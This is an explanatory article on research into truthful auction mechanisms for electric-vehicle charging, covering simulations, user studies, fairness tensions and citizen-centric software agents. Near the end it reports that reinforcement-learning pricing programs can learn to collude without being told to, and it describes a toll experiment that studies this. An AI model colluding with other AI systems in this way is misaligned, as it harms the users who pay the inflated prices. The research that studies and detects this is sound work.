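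Votes might also change between two of these points, because the actual charging can differ from the schedules in the imagined futures. To prevent this, the system fixes the charging plan for promised cars until the next point, then immediately votes again using that plan. It repeats this until nothing changes. New arrivals can still use any spare electricity. Stein and colleagues prove that, under these rules, a driver who gets a promise would still get one if she valued charging more, needed less electricity, could charge faster, arrived earlier or left later. This makes the allocation monotonic, so critical-value payments make the mechanism truthful.

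They tested the mechanism with journeys from the same UK trial, in a neighbourhood of 50 homes with up to 100 cars. Some drivers would pay only about the usual price of electricity, while others would pay roughly the price of a taxi. The table compares four ways of choosing which cars to charge.

| Binding promises? | Forecast? | Truthful? | Share of the offline optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | About 93% |
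| No | Yes | No | About 93% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Under 35% in the worst setting |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92% to 97% |

Without promises, the forecast made no significant difference, because the scheduler could drop a low-value driver when a higher-value one arrived. With promises but no forecast, early low-value drivers used up the capacity. This did the most damage when a quarter of the drivers had high values. The full mechanism sometimes beat the schedulers that made no promises, because those schedulers wasted electricity on cars they started charging and then dropped.

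The two schedulers without promises received honest reports, so the experiment measures how much performance is lost by ensuring truthfulness, not how much harm lying would do. Stein and colleagues drew the imagined futures from the same data as the actual arrivals. A real operator's forecast would probably be worse, and the result without a forecast suggests that forecast quality could matter a lot.

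### Uncertain costs, several stations and reservations

Later work drops some of these assumptions. In *Price-based Online Mechanisms for Settings with Uncertain Future Procurement Costs* (Hayakawa, Gerding and colleagues, 2018), the operator has to buy electricity and learns its cost only when the time comes to use it. The mechanism sets a price for every quantity a driver might receive, without using her own reported values, and gives her the quantity that is best for her at those prices. Prices can fall while she waits but never rise. The schedule never gives her units that it might later have to take back, and the mechanism doesn't need burning.

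Hayakawa and colleagues prove that no mechanism can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum in this setting. Suppose a driver values two units together at £10 and one unit alone at nothing, and the first unit costs £4. If the operator buys the first unit and the second then costs £9, the operator has wasted money. If the operator doesn't buy the first unit and the second would have cost £3, the operator has missed a gain of £3.

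In simulations, fixing prices when drivers arrived worked well if the operator could predict costs or if supply was very tight. In one setting with unpredictable costs and looser supply, adjusting prices as costs became known produced about 14% more welfare and 32% more revenue. But adjusting prices this way can leave the operator with a loss, and welfare can become negative when supply is very tight.

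Rigas, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism Design for Efficient Offline and Online Allocation of Electric Vehicles*, used station data from Athens to study which station each driver should use. They compared VCG payments with a fixed mark-up on the cost of electricity. Drivers can gain by exaggerating their values under the fixed price, because the planner first picks drivers partly by their reported values, and a higher report doesn't raise the price. When a tenth of the drivers overstated their values by 80%, the liars' utility rose by 6.07% under the fixed price and fell by 9.09% under VCG. VCG also served up to 2.2% more cars, but it charged higher prices when stations were crowded. The main version plans a whole day in advance. An online version, which processed requests in batches, served 95.6% as many cars on average.

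Su, Ju and colleagues (2025), an independent team at Berkeley, object that online mechanisms ignore what some drivers already know about their arrival times. In *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations*, they let drivers reserve a session the day before and exchange it on the day if their plans change. If the operator runs these exchanges with VCG and treats each reservation as the driver's property, it may have to pay out more than it collects. Su and colleagues also prove that no mechanism can satisfy all of their requirements, which include efficiency, honesty, no loss for the operator and no loss for drivers who keep their reservations. They propose selling reservations in a VCG auction and using the results to guide posted prices on the day. This is approximately efficient if drivers' values change little overnight, but it guarantees honesty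 only in the market on the day.

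## Do the guarantees hold for real people, and do they serve social goals?

All these mechanisms require drivers to state what electricity is worth to them. That depends on where they will have to drive, which they may not yet know. In *Evaluating Market User Interfaces for Electric Vehicle Charging using Bid2Charge*, Stein, Gerding and colleagues give the example of a driver with an empty battery who might make three trips tomorrow.

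Her trip to the office is certain, uses 5 kWh and is worth $20 to her. A visit to the gym uses 4 kWh and is worth $5, but there is only a 50% chance that she will be free to go. There is also a 5% chance of an emergency trip to an important customer, which uses 7 kWh and is worth $200. The gym is near the office, so visiting both uses only 6 kWh. To report honestly, she has to work out the following values:

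| Charge | What she can do with it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kWh or less | Nothing | $0 |
| 4 kWh | Gym, if she is free | $2.50 |
| 5 kWh | Office | $20 |
| 6 kWh | Office, and gym if she is free | $22.50 |
| 7 kWh | Customer in an emergency, otherwise as for 6 kWh | $31.38 |

The last figure is 0.05 × $200 + 0.95 × $22.50. The fifth unit adds $17.50, the sixth $2.50 and the seventh almost $9. Her values neither fall with each unit, as the mechanism for hybrids requires, nor come all at once, as the mechanism for pure electric cars assumes. A VCG auction could handle these values, but only if she calculated them. In reality she would also have to consider how she could use any leftover charge on later days.

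### Bidding in Bid2Charge

Stein and colleagues built an online game, Bid2Charge, to see how well people cope with this. The player drives an electric delivery van. Each day the player sees the possible deliveries, how likely each one is and what it pays, and then bids for electricity. After the auction, the player learns how much charge the van received and which deliveries are available, and chooses which to make.

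The prices worked like those in a VCG auction, so players did best by bidding their true value for each amount. But a computer drew the prices at random, and the players didn't compete with each other. The game therefore tests whether people can work out and state their values, not whether they would try to outwit their neighbours.

Each player got one of three bidding screens at random. On the fully expressive screen, players could enter a separate value for every amount of electricity. On the two-number screen, they entered a price per kWh and a maximum number of kWh. On the three-option screen, they chose $1, $2 or $4 per kWh.

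*Market Interfaces for Electric Vehicle Charging* (Stein, Gerding and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies with 319 players from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Players received $2.50 plus a bonus that rose with their profit in the game. In the first study, 130 people played for 30 simulated days. Users of the fully expressive screen made an average profit of $66.96, compared with $91.38 for the two-number screen and $91.93 for the three-option screen. The researchers had expected the fully expressive screen to do at least as well as the others, because it allowed more bids. Its users also spent 689 seconds on their bids, while users of the three-option screen spent 502.

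The more precise screen hindered people, and even a perfectly rational player would have lost little by using a simpler one, probably because unused charge keeps its value for later days.

In the second study, 189 people each played three 10-day games. In the first game, players made $26.80 with the two-number screen, about 70% more than the $15.60 they made with the fully expressive one. With practice, users of the fully expressive screen caught up but did not overtake the others, and they still took about twice as long to bid as users of a three-option screen. Real drivers would bid only once or twice a day, so they might take weeks to get the same practice.

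A simpler screen may have no room for a driver's true values. She then can't report them, so the theoretical guarantee that honesty is her best choice no longer applies. She has to pick the best available approximation, and how well she does depends on the options offered. An ideal player would have chosen the highest of the three prices only 2% to 3% of the time, but people chose it 11% to 26% of the time. In the second study, players whose top option was $3 made more profit than those whose top option was $4, although an ideal player would have done equally well with either.

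The choice of screen can also affect behaviour without changing the auction. In the first study, users of the three-option screen spent $208.44 on electricity and earned $300.37 from deliveries. Users of the two-number screen spent $148.50 and earned $239.89, so they made almost the same profit with about 20% less electricity. Having to enter a maximum may have prompted them to limit their demand. An operator that wanted to save energy might prefer that screen. However, the second study found no significant difference in electricity use, perhaps because it offered fewer deliveries per day, so the effect is uncertain.

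Both studies had low stakes. Stein and colleagues point out that missing a real journey is a serious inconvenience, so drivers may bid more cautiously in practice. The studies also measured each player's profit rather than social welfare. An inflated bid in the game hurt only the bidder, but outside the game it could take electricity from a neighbour who needed it more.

### When people do not understand the guarantee

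Some of the strongest criticism of this approach comes from the Southampton group itself. In *Adaptive Incentive Engineering in Citizen-Centric AI* (2024), Koohy, Buermann and colleagues, including Stein and Gerding, argue that truthfulness, the proven property that users can't gain by lying, achieves nothing if users don't understand it and lie anyway to try to get a better deal. They cite an experimental study of misreporting in the system that matches doctors to hospital residencies, and they expect more confusion when a learning program sets the incentives.

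They also complain that researchers choose concepts because the mathematics is convenient. Individual rationality, for example, is defined by comparing taking part with staying out, but real users may have a rival service to turn to or a contract that locks them in. Budget balance usually applies to a single round, while a company has to make a profit over years. Relaxed versions of truthfulness, which allow small gains from lying, are easy to analyse, but nobody knows whether users would accept them.

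Koohy and colleagues doubt that truthfulness is always worth the lost efficiency. Sometimes manipulation is difficult, or its benefits shrink as the market grows, and serving every vulnerable user may matter more than truthfulness. The hybrid-car simulations partly support this doubt, since drivers could gain little on average by lying even when the system never burned units.

Their alternative is adaptive incentive engineering, which means continually adjusting incentives as conditions and users' preferences change. The incentives could include recognition, reviews, carbon credits or green badges, not just money.

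Stein had already helped to test badges in a field experiment on the World Community Grid, whose volunteers donate spare computing power to science. Cicognani, Stein and colleagues (2023) offered existing volunteers a public badge for recruiting others. According to *Outputs*, the publication list of Stein's Citizen-Centric AI Systems team (CCAIS), the badges increased recruitment and worked better when volunteers had to recruit more people to earn one, but the overall effect was modest.

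Koohy and colleagues also describe tensions that an adaptive system would have to manage:

- Everyone should have fair access to incentives, but people with different needs may require different ones.
- A resilient system keeps some resources in reserve for emergencies, while an efficient one uses as few resources as possible.
- Users should be free to choose their incentives, but the service still has to coordinate them for the common good and remain profitable.

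The paper is a research agenda and doesn't offer a mechanism to resolve these tensions. Adaptation could also create new reasons to misbehave. For example, if an operator offers bigger rewards to drivers who refuse to delay charging, flexible drivers have a reason to refuse too.

Koohy and colleagues describe the practical use of adaptive incentives as "very limited". The charging mechanisms in the previous section have been tested in simulations based on recorded journeys, and the 2017 Bid2Charge paper describes plans for trials with real vehicles. CCAIS's list of publications from 2024 to mid-2026 includes no such trial of a truthful charging mechanism. Stein's *IFAAMAS Board Election Statement* mentions extensive work with Jaguar Land Rover, IBM and Toyota, but that isn't evidence that any of them uses these mechanisms.

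### Agents that act for citizens

If people find it hard to state their values, software could do it for them. *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems* (Stein and Yazdanpanah, 2023) proposes giving every citizen a personal agent that learns what its owner wants and deals with service providers on the owner's behalf. It might book a taxi, or run the heating when renewable electricity is cheap. The owner's data would stay on a personal device or with a trusted third party, and providers would receive only what they need for each transaction.

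Stein and Yazdanpanah want such systems to learn citizens' needs, act for their benefit, treat them fairly and explain decisions so people can audit them. The University of Southampton's page on Stein's fellowship adds that the systems should resist strategic manipulation, so nobody can exploit them at others' expense. Citizens and other stakeholders should also be able to change how the systems behave.

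These aims can conflict. In the street auction from the first section, Ann can check her £4 price only if she sees what Ben and Cat reported, which they may want to keep private. An independent auditor could check it for her, but she would have to trust the auditor. Drivers could also vote strategically if they were allowed to vote on changes to the rules.

The group has made some progress on learning preferences. Shafipour, Stein and Ahipasaoglu (2024) developed an agent that shows a driver several routes with different charging stops and learns from her choices how she weighs time against cost. In tests on real drivers' preference data, it found the best routes after only a few questions. Ethical preferences are harder to observe, so Deshmukh, Stein and colleagues (2025) built a game to draw them out.

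### What alignment means here

Koohy and colleagues say they aim to engineer incentives to "align the behaviour of AI systems with citizen end-users' values and preferences". The mechanism-design work seeks this alignment through payments that make it in agents' interest to report honestly, and through an allocation rule that uses those reports to pursue a goal the designer has chosen. Neither changes what the agents want. Ann still wants the cheapest slot she can get, and she would lie if a different rule rewarded lying.

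The designer's goal may not be fair. Social welfare measures how much a slot is worth to drivers by what they would pay for it. Koohy and colleagues warn that richer neighbourhoods can afford better transport services, so a system may unintentionally favour them. In the street auction, Ben outbids Cat by £6 to £4. If Cat has less money, she may need the slot more than he does, and the designer could not tell this from honest reports.

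The designer could choose a different goal, such as counting every pound Cat reports as two. Her £4 then counts as £8, and she and Ann win the slots. Cat pays £3, the lowest report that would still match Ben's once doubled, and Ann pays £6. Honesty remains every driver's best choice, although the total value in money falls from £15 to £13. But the operator must be able to verify who has a low income, because if drivers declared it themselves, they would all have a reason to claim the double weight.

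Adding a protection to an existing mechanism can also destroy its truthfulness. A study by Tasnim, Trevorrow and Ajmeri shows how this could happen in Amsterdam's school system. It appears in the *Proceedings of the Fourth International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2026*, which Stein co-edited with Yazdanpanah, Ajmeri and colleagues. In the study's model, students take turns in random order, and each gets the highest-ranked school on their list that still has room. This rule normally rewards honest lists. But the city also promises a place at a listed school to anyone who lists enough schools and gets none of them, and expands schools by about 4% to make room.

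A student who likes only three schools may have to list eight. If they honestly fill the rest of the list with schools they find acceptable, they may end up at one of those. If they instead fill it with schools that are almost certain to be full, they either get one of their three favourites or qualify for the guarantee. Tasnim and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this strategy is never worse than honesty and can be better. In simulations with 100 artificial students, the extra places ran out when more than 60% of students used it.

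People who feel unfairly treated may also leave. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in the same volume, simulated loan applicants who drop out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing others unjustly refused. With no fairness rule, 15% were still applying in the fifth round, compared with 18% to 24% under three fairness rules. Without a rule, the system also seemed to become fairer over time, but only because disadvantaged applicants had left. A mechanism that satisfies individual rationality may still lose users this way, because the condition covers only their gains and losses, not whether they feel fairly treated.

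### Collusion between learning agents

Truthful mechanisms are open to collusion, as when Ann paid Cat to stay out of the auction. Software makes collusion harder to police because programs may learn it without being told to. Koohy and colleagues cite Kastius and Schlosser's finding that programs that set prices by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) can collude unintentionally and without communicating. In a charging market, rival operators' programs might learn to keep prices high even though each operator had told its program only to seek profit.

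Koohy, Stein and Gerding studied a market of this kind in a paper in the *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2025*. They simulated two competing roads, each with a program that learned to raise or lower the toll to increase that road's profit. The table compares the learned tolls with random ones. Travel time is in simulation steps, and profit is per vehicle.

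| Cars | Average travel time, learned tolls | Average travel time, random tolls | Profit, learned tolls | Profit, random tolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 26.7 | 32.5 | 13.4 | 46.1 |
| 750 | 117.1 | 151.8 | 66.0 | 47.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,739.9 | 2,083.5 | 90.4 | 46.6 |

Self-interested pricing served a social goal in this experiment because drivers spent less time travelling. Travel times were also at least as equal as under random tolls at every traffic level. But this measure of equality does not account for who pays the tolls, so it would not show whether poorer drivers pay a larger share of their income or avoid the faster road.

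It is unclear from the profits whether the programs colluded. In light traffic, the programs earned much less than random tolls did, which looks more like competition. In heavy traffic, they earned almost twice as much as random tolls, which could reflect scarce road space or collusion; the experiment did not separate the two. In 2023, according to CCAIS, Koohy proposed research on detecting and preventing unintentional collusion, but the 2025 toll paper doesn't test for it.

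The toll model also differs in method from the earlier mechanisms, which came with proofs. Drivers see the tolls and choose a road without reporting their values to anyone, so a proof of truthfulness doesn't apply. The evidence for learned tolls comes only from the situations the researchers simulated.

### An agent that misreads its owner

A personal agent may also misjudge what its user wants, and truthful payments can't remove that risk. Suppose Cat's agent wrongly concludes that a slot is worth £7 to her and reports that figure in the original auction. She takes Ben's slot and loses £2, just as if she had lied, even though the agent reported exactly what it believed and the auction worked as designed.

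Small mistakes often don't harm the owner, because they don't change whether she wins or what she pays. In this auction, she also never loses more than the amount by which the agent misjudged the value. Execution-contingent VCG gives less protection, because a provider that overestimates its own speed can cause losses for an honest one. Auditing might help Cat find the error afterwards, but she would need to see what her agent believed about her as well as an explanation of the auction.

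One of Stein's 2026 papers instead changes the agents' aims. Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues give each agent an adjustable sense of identity, so that it counts other agents' welfare as partly its own. They simulated repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The right combination of identity and trust sustained cooperation and limited exploitation. But someone has to give an agent these aims, and an owner who only wants the cheapest charge would have a reason to use a selfish agent instead. A shared charging system would therefore still need rules that work when some agents are selfish.
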